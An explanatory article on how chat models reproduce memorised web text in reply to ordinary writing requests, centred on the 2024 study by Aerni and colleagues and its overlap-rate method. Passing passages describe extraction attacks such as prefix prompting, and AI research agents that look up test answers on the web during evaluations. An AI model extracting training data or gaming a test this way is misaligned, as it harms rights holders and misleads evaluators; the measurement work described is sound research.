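# How ordinary writing requests lead chat models to reproduce memorised web text

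## What does it mean for a chat model to reproduce memorised text when nobody asked it to?

A person who asks a chat model such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for an article normally expects new writing, but occasionally part of the reply already exists, word for word, on the web. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave several such models a few thousand everyday writing tasks and searched a large collection of web text for the wording of the replies. When asked to "Write an encyclopedia article about black holes," Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus included consecutive sentences from Wikipedia about the faint radiation that black holes give off and the history of the idea. The request had not mentioned Wikipedia, quoted from it or asked for a copy of any text.

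Aerni and colleagues coined the term "non-adversarial reproduction" for cases where a model outputs training text word for word in answer to an ordinary request, one meant to get useful text rather than to extract training data. The user usually has no way to notice the copying, and may take the text for new writing and pass it on without crediting the source.

### How a passage gets into a model and out again

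A language model handles text in tokens, units of about three to four characters of English. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program samples one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), an essay on memorisation for lawyers, gives the example of "once upon a". A model whose training data included fairy tales will probably give "time" the highest probability. The same process produces both new and memorised sentences, and it does not mark which ones are memorised.

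The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly the units of its neural network act on one another. During pretraining, the first stage of training, an algorithm works through an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Most of what the weights encode applies across many documents, such as grammar, facts and the usual structure of a news report, but some of it is specific to particular passages. A model has memorised a training passage when its weights store that passage beyond what general knowledge of the language would let the model predict.

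The probability that a model produces a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given those before it. If a model gives the right next token a probability of 0.9 every time and samples according to these probabilities, it will complete a given run of 50 tokens about once in 200 attempts. At 0.99, it will do so about three times in five. Knowing English well is often enough to guess the next word but rarely enough to guess the next forty, so a model is likely to produce a long exact run only where training has pushed the probabilities for that passage close to 1.

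Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. A base model that receives the request about black holes might continue with a list of further essay topics. Post-training then turns the base model into a chat assistant, which answers the request instead. This changes how the model responds much more than it changes which passages the model has memorised. Aerni and colleagues note that post-training seems to stop most simple attempts to extract memorised text, but that determined attackers have still recovered large amounts of pretraining text from chat models.

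A model can store a passage that no user sees, either because no prompt leads to it or because the company running the service filters it out. Cooper and Grimmelmann call memorisation a "back-end" phenomenon, a property the model has once training ends, and they place copied output at the "front end", where a prompt goes in and a reply comes out. Researchers cannot simply read passages off the weights, so they mostly infer storage from output. A failed attempt to get a passage out proves little about whether the model holds it.

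In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) make a related distinction about model outputs. They separate capability, which is what a tester can deliberately get a model to reproduce, from propensity, which is what the model reproduces without such an attempt. Non-adversarial reproduction is a matter of propensity. A model could have memorised a lot of text but have a low propensity to output it, so a test of one cannot replace a test of the other.

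### Between the stock phrase and the extracted article

Any text repeats earlier text if it is cut into short enough pieces. Aerni and colleagues mention "Paris is the capital of France" and "to the best of my understanding" as things a model must retain to answer questions and write fluently, and nobody would call either of them copying. A somewhat longer match may be either a common expression or a fragment of somebody's text. One of Meta's Llama models produced "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which thousands of people could write without having read it anywhere in particular. Claude 3 Opus produced "they had to be very careful not to let the German", which is about as long but turned up on only a handful of web pages.

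The extreme case is deliberate extraction, in which a person tries to make a model output memorised training text. In a common method called prefix prompting, the tester gives the model the opening of a document and checks whether it continues with the original. The New York Times used this method in examples it submitted to a court in December 2023, with openings from one sentence to several paragraphs long. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, continued with hundreds of words from the newspaper's articles, with only scattered changes. Extraction studies have tended to count only matches of at least 50 tokens (150 to 200 characters). For most prose, a match that long is unlikely to be a coincidence.

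Non-adversarial reproduction falls between these extremes. The copied strings are often longer than an idiom and shorter than an extracted article, though they can be long, as in the black hole passage. No one has tried to extract them. To make this precise, Aerni and colleagues define a benign prompt as one that serves "some realistic user task" and that its author did not explicitly design "for the goal of extracting training data".

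Whether reproduction counts as non-adversarial depends only on the prompt. Claude 3 Opus produced the sentences in answer to a seven-word request for an encyclopedia article, so they count as non-adversarial reproduction. If somebody had pasted in the opening of Wikipedia's article to see what followed, and received the same sentences, that would have been extraction, even though the stored text is the same.

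The definition is somewhat loose. The researchers wrote many of the requests themselves to look for copying, but the requests count as ordinary because a student who needed a tutorial on web servers could have typed the same words. A request for the full text of a famous poem is harder to classify because the task is realistic but the user knowingly asks for existing text, unlike someone who asks for a new article and gets a copied paragraph in it.

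Writers use the older word "regurgitation" in different ways. Aerni and colleagues take it from earlier research on attacks, where it meant exact training text that an adversary had extracted, and they coined "non-adversarial reproduction" as a contrast. Cooper and Grimmelmann use regurgitation for any exact or near-exact copy of a piece of training data in a model's output, whatever the user intended, and extraction for the narrower case in which the user meant to get it. In their scheme, non-adversarial reproduction is roughly regurgitation without extraction, but the definitions don't match exactly because Cooper and Grimmelmann have substantial portions of a work in mind and allow small differences, while Aerni and colleagues count only exact matches of at least 50 characters.

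### Why the middle case needed measuring

The Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft brought the question into public view. OpenAI (2024) replied on 8 January in a statement titled *OpenAI and journalism*. The company called regurgitation a "rare bug" and memorisation a "rare failure of the learning process" that is more common when content appears more than once in the training data. It wrote that the Times seemed to have manipulated its prompts, often by including lengthy excerpts of articles, and to have either instructed the model to regurgitate or picked its examples from many attempts. OpenAI said such use was "not typical or allowed user activity".

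That reply combined a claim about cause with a claim about frequency. The economist Tyler Cowen made much the same point about cause in a joke that Cooper and Grimmelmann quote. With a fine enough way of measuring a toothpick and translating the result into English, one can find today's New York Times on it, so one might as well sue the toothpick company. But the instructions for reading the toothpick would have to contain the whole newspaper, while a prompt with the first paragraph of an article does not contain the fifth, and a bare request for an encyclopedia entry contains even less. Cooper and Grimmelmann therefore treat copied output as a symptom of something that happened in training, and they point out that a model with a passage in its weights could produce it for any user, whatever their intentions.

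This seems right, but "could" leaves open how often it happens. OpenAI's statement didn't measure ordinary use, and the frequency can't be worked out from where the text resides. Developers have continued to describe reproduction as rare. In September 2026, Microsoft told a court that 59,545 of 8.2 million chats with its Copilot assistant shared at least 16 words with the plaintiffs' news content (Abu-Fadel, *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims*, 2026). The next month, OpenAI cited 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats (PayAuthors, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026). Those counts come from a dispute over particular publishers' work, so they don't give a rate for copying from the web at large.

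When Aerni and colleagues began their study, the evidence they could cite on ordinary use concerned computer code. GitHub (2021) had studied an earlier product also called Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Nearly 300 employees used it in their daily work during an internal trial. Albert Ziegler, the engineer who ran the study, collected 453,780 Python suggestions from 396 "user weeks", each a calendar week in which one person actively used the tool on Python code. He could compare the suggestions with the actual training data, which outside researchers can seldom do.

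Ziegler first used an automatic filter to keep only suggestions that shared a run of at least 60 "words" with the training code. Brackets and punctuation marks counted as words, and the run could include code the user had already typed. This left 473 suggestions, or 185 after near-repeats of the same case were removed. Ziegler then set aside 144 that did not fit his idea of a quotation: long repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers, and code for tasks that practically everyone writes the same way. He called the remaining 41 recitations. That is one for every ten user weeks, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 13 weeks, or about one in 11,000 suggestions.

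All 41 cases matched code in at least ten different files, and 35 matched code in more than a hundred. They tended to occur at the beginning of a file, where Copilot had little context. In one instance, it suggested starting an empty file with the GNU General Public License, a standard software licence that appeared more than 700,000 times in its training data. Ziegler concluded that Copilot could quote code verbatim but rarely did, and that when it did, it mostly quoted "code that everybody quotes".

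The low rate is not a reliable guide to chat models. The 60-word threshold missed shorter copies, and the hand-sorting removed whatever looked standard, which is reasonable but makes the final count partly a matter of judgement (GitHub published the matched snippets so that others could sort them differently). More importantly, the tool rarely recited when programmers were deep inside files with unique contents, where they spend most of their time. Someone who asks a chat model for an encyclopedia article may give it only one sentence of context. If thin context favours recitation, that request is more like an empty file than like the ordinary programming work that produced the low average. GitHub itself soon changed the tool to require a minimum of existing content in a file before making suggestions.

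Aerni and colleagues found no comparable evaluation of chat models, so they ran one in 2024. In June 2026, Barmina and colleagues wrote that few works had measured reproduction without adversarial prompting, and named only two, including the study by Aerni and colleagues. Their own experiments add conditions in which nobody gives the model training text, such as no prompt at all, a single common word or an isolated sentence. They note that these inputs don't represent what real users type. The 2024 experiment remains the main source on actual writing requests.

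### Memory, prompt and fetched page

A chat model's answer can contain existing text for reasons other than memorisation. Users often include such text in their requests. Aerni and colleagues give the example of an essay prompt that quotes the well-known saying about the definition of insanity. The essay will very likely repeat the saying, which appears all over the web, but the model could have copied it from the prompt. To correct for this, they take the length of each match and subtract the length of the longest stretch it shares with the prompt.

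Many chat services can also look up web pages while they prepare an answer, and the model may then copy from those pages. In July 2023 OpenAI took down a ChatGPT feature after learning that it could "reproduce real-time content in unintended ways". Content newer than the training data cannot be in the weights, so the model could not have memorised it. Text copied from a fetched page and text reproduced from memory may look the same to the owner, but the remedies differ. A service has the address of any page it fetches and can display it beside the answer, whereas someone has to search for the origin of a memorised passage afterwards.

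Only copying from memory counts as non-adversarial reproduction. Counting matching words is not enough to identify it, because the model may have copied them from the prompt or from another document it had access to. In the black hole case, the request was too short to supply the passage and Claude 3 Opus could not open web pages, so the Wikipedia sentences had to come from its weights.

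## How is a test with ordinary writing requests built and scored?

The test needs requests that real users might type, the models' replies, a large body of text to search for the wording of those replies, and a rule for turning the matches into a score. Choices about each of these can raise or lower the result. The procedure Aerni and colleagues used in 2024 is the most complete example.

### The requests

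The researchers divided writing into three types. Creative writing covers stories and other invention, expository writing explains, informs or instructs, and argumentative writing judges or persuades. They chose five tasks for each type and wrote or collected 3,696 prompts across the 15 tasks.

| Text type | Tasks with 20 prompts each | Larger tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Creative | Travel blog posts, personal blog posts, fictional letters, satire | 1,000 story ideas from Reddit |
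| Expository | Tutorials, encyclopedia articles, news about events before the models' training data ended, news about later events | 1,000 questions from Reddit |
| Argumentative | Persuasive essays, recommendation letters, statements of purpose | 726 requests for film reviews, 750 for book reviews |

For nearly all of the small tasks, the researchers used a fixed template and filled in the topics by hand. For example, they completed "Write a tutorial about" with changing a tyre or building a blog with WordPress, and "Write an encyclopedia article about" with evolution or dogs. For the essays, however, they took seven assignments from a published essay collection and invented the other 13.

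The researchers used outside sources for the larger tasks. They took posts from two Reddit forums, r/WritingPrompts, where people post ideas for stories, and r/explainlikeimfive, where people ask for simple explanations. They chose posts from May to July 2024 so that the prompts themselves would not be in any model's training data. For films, they started with the 250 top-rated titles on IMDb and dropped eight recent ones, because every model had to know the film. They asked for a positive review, a negative review and a review with no verdict specified for each film, and did the same for 250 famous books.

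Reddit posts and reviews make up 94 per cent of the prompts, so a plain average over all replies would mostly describe stories, simple explanations and reviews. The researchers instead balanced their averages over tasks and text types. With equal weight for each task, one encyclopedia prompt counts as much as 50 Reddit prompts. Tasks with few prompts therefore still affect the overall average, but that average depends on which 15 tasks the researchers chose. Equal weights also don't match real use, because people don't ask chat models for satire, recommendation letters and encyclopedia articles equally often.

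To see whether the choice of prompts mattered, the researchers also scored 72,839 replies from two public collections of real conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. They used only the first exchange of each English conversation, and only if the reply had at least 500 characters. These conversations show what people actually typed, but the replies come from older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so they are mainly a check on the prompts rather than a second measurement of the same models.

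### The replies

The researchers sent their own prompts to eleven models: three GPT-4 models from OpenAI, three Claude models from Anthropic, three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5. They used companies' programming interfaces and, in the main experiment, added no system prompt (the standing instructions that a chat product places before the user's message). They also tested OpenAI's o1 models, but left them out of the averages because they did not accept the same settings.

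One of those settings is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. At 0 the program always takes the most probable token, and higher values make less probable tokens more likely to be chosen. The main results use 0.7, which the researchers consider typical in practice. Repeating the test at 0 gave almost the same overlap rates.

The researchers generated five replies to each prompt in the small tasks and one to each Reddit and review prompt. The five replies were generated at temperature 0.7, each with a different random seed (the number that starts the sequence of random choices). This gave 4,576 replies per model, or about 50,000 across all models. Each model's result for encyclopedia articles is based on 100 replies about only 20 topics. If a model has memorised the Wikipedia article on one of those topics, all five replies may contain parts of it, so the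 100 replies provide less information than replies on 100 different topics would.

Some replies were refusals. A model might, for example, decline to review a book because of copyright concerns. The researchers discarded replies that were shorter than 20 characters or began with one of several stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry, but" or "As an AI". This filter would miss a longer refusal that began differently, which would probably count as a text with little copying.

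They also excluded replies that were missing because of service errors, and this could matter more. Google's service sometimes returned an error labelled "RECITATION" instead of a reply, and OpenAI's models occasionally stopped mid-sentence. The researchers took both to be protections against copying. Because missing replies couldn't be scored, the rates for these models may be lower than they would have been without the protections.

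### A substitute for the training data

None of the companies discloses what its models trained on, so the researchers instead searched a 10-terabyte snapshot of public web text that ends in March 2022. This snapshot is the reference corpus, the indexed text in which the program looks for matches.

They took the idea from *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), who combined four large datasets made for training language models: the Pile, RefinedWeb, RedPajama and Dolma. All four contain text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and some add Wikipedia, scientific papers and code. The combined collection was about 9 terabytes. A company that trains a model on the public web has probably used many of the same pages, though nobody outside the company can check which.

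If a model copies a page that is missing from the snapshot, the copied passage counts as new text, so the test undercounts copying. To estimate by how much, Nasr and colleagues took 494 outputs from ChatGPT, cut them into pieces of 50 tokens and searched for the pieces on Google by hand. They found 150 of the outputs somewhere on the web, but only 70 in their collection. Part of the difference may arise because the people searching Google accepted nearly exact matches, which is a looser standard. The outputs also came from an attack designed to extract training data. Doubling the rates for ordinary requests would therefore be the wrong correction, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

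Nasr and colleagues estimated that doubling their collection might raise the number of matches by only about 20 per cent, provided the added text was of the same kind. The kind of text matters because RefinedWeb produced fewer matches than any of the other three datasets, though it is more than twice the size of the Pile. A snapshot can also resemble one company's training data more closely than another's, so a difference of a few percentage points between two models may be partly due to the snapshot.

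The search also misses any text that first appeared after March 2022, when the snapshot ends. For the models with a known training cut-off, the training data continued for another 17 to 25 months. But the snapshot predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, so hardly any of it can be chatbot output. With a newer snapshot, a tester could find a match between a model's reply and a web page and not know which came first.

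For these reasons, Aerni and colleagues call their matches a lower bound on the reproduction of training data. Pages missing from the snapshot do lead to an undercount. But matches can also overcount memorisation, because a model may produce a string found in the snapshot only because it is a common way to say something. The researchers therefore also scored human-written texts.

### From matches to an overlap rate

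Suppose the reply has $n$ characters, numbered from 0 to $n-1$. To score it, the program first finds, for each position $j$, the longest string that begins there and occurs character for character somewhere in the snapshot. Let $m_j$ be the length of that string.

The next step corrects for text copied from the prompt. Let $p_j$ be the length of the longest unbroken stretch that the match shares with the prompt. The discounted length of the match is $d_j = m_j - p_j$.

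Most characters lie inside several overlapping matches, because nearly every position is the start of a match of some length. The program gives each character the largest discounted length among the matches that cover it. This is the character's reproduction length, $r_i$:

$$r_i = \max_{j \,\le\, i \,<\, j+m_j} d_j$$

Here $i$ is the position of the character, and the condition under "max" restricts the choice to matches that begin at or before $i$ and extend at least as far as $i$. The overlap rate is the share of characters whose reproduction length is at least 50:

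$$\text{overlap rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \mathbf{1}\,[\,r_i \ge 50\,]$$

The expression $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The sum therefore counts the characters that meet the condition, and dividing by $n$ turns the count into a share.

Suppose a 200-character reply contains a single match, which is 70 characters long and shares 15 characters with the prompt. Its discounted length is 70 − 15 = 55, which is above the threshold of 50, so the match counts. The discount applies only to the threshold, so all 70 characters are counted and the overlap rate is 70/200, or 35 per cent.

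If the same match had shared 25 characters with the prompt, the discounted length would have been 45 and the overlap rate zero. Starting the match later would not help, because even if the 25 shared characters came first and the program skipped them, the remaining 45 characters would still be too short.

The researchers reason that a phrase shared with the prompt probably came from the prompt, unless it belongs to a much longer string that is also on the web. That seems sensible, but the formula subtracts any shared stretch, including the name of the topic. For a request about black holes, a 60-character match that contains the words "black holes" is reduced to at most 49 characters, just too short to count. A prompt of several sentences, like the essay assignments, will also tend to share longer stretches with a match by chance. The real threshold is therefore a little above 50 characters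 and varies somewhat from task to task. This affects matches near the threshold but makes no practical difference to a copied paragraph.

### Why report the lengths as well as the average?

Very different replies can have the same overlap rate. A 2,000-character reply has a rate of 10 per cent whether it contains four separate 50-character matches or a single 200-character match. The four short matches could all be stock phrases, while the long one is much more likely to be a passage that somebody else wrote. Averaging over replies hides further differences. An average of 10 per cent could mean that every reply is one-tenth matched text, or that one reply in ten is matched from beginning to end and the rest not at all.

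Matches of 50 characters include both distinctive text and common phrases, and whether 50 is the right threshold is open to dispute. Aerni and colleagues therefore report the distribution of match lengths alongside the average rate. For each length, they give the share of replies that contain a match at least that long. The longest matches are better evidence of memorisation than those near 50 characters.

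Rare, long copies barely change the mean overlap rate. If each reply is 2,000 characters long and one in 10,000 contains a copied passage of 1,000 characters, that passage adds only 0.005 percentage points to the mean, but it may be the only copy in the set that would lead to a lawsuit.

Match lengths can also understate how much of a reply exists elsewhere when the reply is put together from many medium-sized pieces, since no single match needs to be very long. Aerni and colleagues' opening illustration, a model's tutorial on changing a tyre, contains instructions that match two web pages, one from the tyre maker Bridgestone. The overlap rate accounts for such replies because it adds together matches from any number of sources.

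### Searching the actual training data

Reading through 10 terabytes for every position in every reply would take far too long, so most tools for this work use a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that begins there. All occurrences of a phrase are then next to each other in the list, and a program can find them by repeatedly halving the section it searches. For a list of a trillion entries, this takes about 40 steps. Suffix arrays need a lot of storage, and the one for Nasr and colleagues' 9 terabytes of text took up 45 terabytes.

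*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public search engine built on this principle. It covers four open corpora (Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4) with a total of 5 trillion tokens, and takes about 20 milliseconds to count the occurrences of a phrase of any length. Three of the four corpora were also in Nasr and colleagues' collection, so other researchers can now run a similar search without building the index themselves. If a model's training data is undisclosed, though, infini-gram can only search a substitute for it.

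Fully open models avoid that problem because their developers publish all the training data. The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, are one example. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) extends infini-gram into a tool that compares an OLMo model's reply with all of the model's training data, including post-training data. For the largest of the three models first covered, that data contained 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Checking an average reply of about 450 tokens takes under five seconds.

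Like the scoring method above, OLMoTrace begins by looking for the longest match from each position in the reply. At each position, it looks up the entire rest of the reply in the sorted list. The exact text is usually not there, but the search ends where it would have been. Because the list is alphabetical, the entry that shares the longest opening with the rest of the reply must be directly before or after that place. OLMoTrace therefore needs only one lookup per position, while a simpler program would have to try one length after another.

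After that the methods differ, because OLMoTrace is designed to show users interesting matches. It doesn't let a match run past a full stop or a line break, so two copied sentences in a row come out as two matches. It also multiplies the training-data frequencies of each match's tokens and keeps only the matches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the reply. This favours long strings with rare words. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by relevance to the conversation. These steps make the display easier to read, but they mean that the highlighted share of a reply is not an overlap rate and shouldn't be compared with one.

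Text that OLMoTrace matches is certain to be in the model's training data, whereas text matched in a web snapshot may not be. Even so, Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as the cause of what the model wrote. The model may have learned the phrase from thousands of other places, or it may have put the phrase together from its general knowledge of the language, in which case the match is a coincidence.

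The other drawback is the small choice of models. Barmina and colleagues built SimpleTrace, a version of OLMoTrace for large batches, and object that the 2024 study compared replies with a web snapshot instead of the models' real training data. But they point out that requiring complete, public training data rules out most models, even those whose weights anyone can download. At present, testers can use the real corpus only for less common models and need a substitute for the most widely used ones.

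Better substitutes are possible. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a compressed index that takes up only 44 per cent as much space as the text itself. This let them index 46 terabytes of text, including three Common Crawl collections from early 2025. Their program searches the raw bytes of the text rather than tokens, which can sometimes interfere with a search because the same word may have one token after a space and another at the start of a line. Xu and colleagues used the tool to look for test questions that had leaked onto the web, and they too searched for strings of 50 characters. Repeating the 2024 experiment with their index would miss fewer recent pages, but the index would also include web text written by chatbots.

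### Copies with a changed word

All the searches described so far require an exact match, so a small change can hide a short copy completely, though it usually has little effect on a long one. Suppose a model reproduces a 90-character sentence but replaces one word in the middle. The two matching strings are each a little over 40 characters long, which is below the threshold, so the overlap rate for the sentence is zero. If the model makes the same change in the middle of a 300-character passage, both halves are long enough and almost the whole passage still counts. A different spelling, a curly quotation mark in place of a straight one or an added line break can have the same effect as a changed word, and exact matching misses paraphrases and translations altogether.

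This problem is severe in code, because a programmer or a model can rename every variable without changing what the program does. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) compared OLMoTrace with a method designed for code on snippets with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. It did much worse on snippets of more than 15 tokens, because each new name broke the match into short pieces that many files share, so the true source no longer ranked first.

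*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) describes a search program that tolerates changed, added and missing words. The program represents each word by a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways, and looks for sequences in the corpus that are close to the query. To limit the number of possibilities, it builds each candidate phrase word by word and drops the phrase as soon as it no longer occurs in the corpus. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95 per cent of searches finish in under 0.3 seconds.

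They tested how much the tolerant search adds by looking for 2,564 questions from seven tests of language models in that corpus. Exact matching flagged 338 of the questions. The tolerant search flagged another 36, and a check by hand found that 29 of these were real matches, which adds about 9 per cent to what exact matching found. In 18 of the 29, the difference was small, such as an added comma or a missing word, and in the other 11 the web page had the same exercise with different numbers. This figure is a poor guide to how many altered copies a test with writing requests would miss, because people tend to copy test questions onto websites unchanged, while a chat model writing an article may alter what it reproduces much more.

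Allowing approximate matches also brings in phrases that are not copies. When Yoneda and colleagues searched for "olympics gold medalist", the program returned the same phrase with the British spelling "medallist" at 89 per cent similarity, and "olympics silver medalist", which describes a different athlete, at 85 per cent. Someone has to choose a similarity threshold, and the overlap rate would depend on that choice. With exact matching, anyone can check a result by finding the string on the page. That is a good reason to use it for a first measurement, as long as readers remember what it leaves out.

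Near-verbatim recall, which Barmina and colleagues adopted from research on extracting whole books, also allows for small changes. It joins long matching blocks that lie close together, ignores short ones and divides the number of matched words by the length of the source, whereas the overlap rate divides by the length of the reply. If a model reproduces one page of a 300-page book and writes nothing else, its overlap rate is 100 per cent, but its recall of the book is about 0.3 per cent. A user who wants original text will care more about the overlap rate, while the book's publisher may care more about recall.

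### Why web search must be off

A test of memory also has to exclude text from fetched web pages, and many chat products now fetch pages without being asked. OpenAI tells organisations that ChatGPT may search automatically when a prompt could benefit from recent information, although an organisation's administrators can turn this off. Mistral, a French AI company, turns on web search by default in new conversations with its assistant, Le Chat.

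Leaving search on could raise the measured rate if the model quotes old pages, because a sentence from a fetched page can match the snapshot just as a memorised one can. It could also lower the rate if the model relies on pages from after March 2022 instead of what it has memorised, and a tester would see only the net effect of the two.

People who test AI systems on exam questions have met the same difficulty. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes AI research agents that find the test questions, or even the answers, on the web while taking the test. The web could supply the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in one older medical set. The paper's recommended remedies include running the test in a closed environment and recording every search and every page visited.

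The simplest way to test memory is to use the model's API, as Aerni and colleagues did. In OpenAI's API, for instance, web search is off unless the programmer enables it. Telling the model in the prompt not to search is a weaker safeguard, because the model may not comply and the extra instruction changes the request. A tester who wants to know how much copied text a product's users receive, from any source, should leave search on and save the pages that the service opens. Matches with those pages can then be counted separately, although a passage that is both on a fetched page and in the model's weights could have come from either.

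## Which requests bring out the most copied text, and what does it look like?

Requests for encyclopedia articles stood out for the amount of copied text they produced in the 2024 test by Aerni and colleagues. On average, more than 27 per cent of the characters in those replies belonged to a string of at least 50 characters that already existed on the web. Half of the short stories contained no such string. The figures are dated because newer models have replaced those tested, but no later study appears to have compared as many kinds of writing.

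### Rates by model and by kind of writing

Averaged over all 15 tasks, the overlap rate ranged from about 7 per cent for Google's Gemini 1.5 models to just over 15 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. All the Claude and Llama models were above 10 per cent.

The kind of writing affected the rate of copied text more than the choice of model did. Claude 3 Opus's average rate was about twice that of the Gemini models, while expository writing had 3 to 10 times the rate of creative writing, depending on the model. Every expository task had a higher average than every creative task, and every model also had a higher rate for expository writing than for argumentative writing.

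Tasks of the same type still differed a lot. Fictional travel blog posts and stories based on Reddit ideas are both creative writing, but in half of the travel posts more than 5 per cent of the text matched the web, while half of the stories had no match. The figure for stories combines all the models. When each model family was measured separately, only OpenAI's GPT models had a median of zero, so a typical story from the other families contained at least one matching fragment.

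The overall average is therefore a poor guide to any particular use. It weights all 15 tasks equally, so encyclopedia articles, at 27 per cent, contribute only about 1.8 percentage points to it. Someone who used these models mainly for reference articles would have received far more copied text than the average. At that 27 per cent rate, a 3,000-character article contains about 800 characters of matching text, or roughly 130 words.

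### Real conversations and random choices

The researchers found similar overlap rates in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, the two collections of real conversations, which is good evidence that the copying did not depend on invented prompts. It is weaker evidence for the rates themselves, because the older models in the logs might have copied less on the same requests, and real users' requests might have offset this by bringing out more copying.

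The logs also cover models unevenly. One version of Llama 2 wrote 10,088 of the 14,675 replies from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote all the WildChat replies. Aerni and colleagues report the results by model, not by type of request, so their results do not show whether requests for encyclopedia articles and tutorials also brought out the most copied text in real use.

Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 raised the overlap rates only marginally. For strongly memorised passages, that is what the arithmetic predicts. Suppose the right next token has a probability of 0.99 and a single alternative has the remaining 0.01. At temperature 0.7, the program raises both numbers to the power 1/0.7 and rescales them so that they add up to 1:

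$$\frac{0.99^{1/0.7}}{0.99^{1/0.7} + 0.01^{1/0.7}} \approx 0.9986$$

A run of 50 such tokens then comes out complete about 93 times in 100, compared with every time at temperature 0. Temperature makes more difference where the model gives its most likely next word a lower probability. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025), which measures originality by runs of words, reports that changing the temperature tends to improve either originality or quality at the expense of the other. This is consistent with the 2024 result, which covers only two settings and counts only longer strings, but it is a reason not to assume that temperature never matters.

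### A few very long copies

Nearly every reply in the 2024 test contained a match of 30 characters, which is only five or six words. About 2.5 per cent contained a match of at least 100 characters, and about 0.01 per cent, or one in 10,000, contained one of at least 1,000. The longest matches are easy to miss in a small test, but a company that answered a million requests like those in the test each day would send out about 100 replies a day with a match of at least 1,000 characters.

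The table gives the longest match from each of the eleven models in the main test.

| Model | Characters | Request | Matching passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,170 | Encyclopedia article about black holes | Prose on their radiation and the history of the idea |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1,024 | Tutorial on setting up an Nginx web server | Configuration file |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 833 | Encyclopedia article about water | Prose on the uses of water |
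| Llama 3.1 8B and 405B | 699 | Tutorial on building a program with Tkinter | Code for a window with two buttons |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 660 | Tutorial on computer vision | Code that finds faces in a video |
| GPT-4o | 605 | Tutorial on the transformer, a type of neural network | Code for one part of the network |
| GPT-4o-mini | 513 | Tutorial on computer vision | Code that locates objects in a picture |
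| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 401 | News article on the first observation of gravitational waves | Prose explaining the discovery |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 237 | Tutorial on building a chat program with Socket.io | Code that sets up a server |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 219 | Tutorial on computer vision | Code that loads an object-recognition model |

All of these requests were for expository writing, although the researchers sent each model far more requests for stories and reviews. Only Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku produced a match longer than 1,000 characters.

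A model with a low average rate could still copy a long passage. The Gemini models had the lowest average rate, yet Gemini 1.5 Pro produced one of the longest copied passages, even though Google's service blocked some replies for suspected recitation. Llama 3.1 70B had an average above 10 per cent, but its longest match was only 219 characters. A company choosing between these two models by average rate would have picked the one with the longer match. However, each model's longest match is a single observation, so another set of requests could easily have changed the order.

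Different models also reproduced the same text. The smallest and largest Llama 3.1 models gave exactly the same 699 characters of code for Tkinter, a toolkit for making windows and buttons in the programming language Python. In a separate test, OpenAI's o1-mini answered the black hole request with a 413-character match that shares several lines with the passage from Claude 3 Opus. Two people who ask models from different companies for an article on black holes could therefore receive some of the same sentences and take them for new writing.

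In a few replies, almost all of the text matched text on the web. The models had usually joined several long pieces from different sources, so a user who searched for one suspicious sentence would find the page it came from but could miss the source of the next paragraph.

### Code, prose and quotations

The copied text differed by genre, and in tutorials it was mostly code. Aerni and colleagues examined each model's five longest matches in response to tutorial requests, and all but one contained code or configuration settings. A tutorial on building a program normally includes sample code, even though none of the 15 tasks was specifically a programming task.

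Part of this code is boilerplate, standard wording that programmers repeat nearly unchanged. For the chat program, Llama 3.1 405B wrote 193 characters that load the necessary libraries and start a server. GPT-4o-mini began an example on language processing with 219 characters of import lines, which make ready-made functions available in Python. Two programmers using the same libraries could independently write almost identical lines.

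Other matches contain details that two programmers would be unlikely to choose independently. Claude 3 Haiku's tutorial on the chat program reproduced 670 characters of the browser script, including every variable name. Asked for the same tutorial, GPT-4 Turbo reproduced 345 characters of the page's styling code, including the widths and padding of its boxes. GPT-4o-mini's object-recognition code repeated even the short explanatory comments. Aerni and colleagues think that snippets this long, with matching variables and comments, are unlikely to be coincidences.

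The Nginx match is the clearest case of a model reproducing a whole document. It contains blocks of settings for encryption, logging, compression and so on, each with a heading, as well as settings that are switched off but left in the file and a note on the security flaw that led to the removal of an old encryption protocol. A tutorial for beginners doesn't need most of these lines. But somebody setting up a server may want exactly the standard file, and would be worse off if the model had reworded the settings. The 2024 test counts this useful repetition the same way it counts a copied essay.

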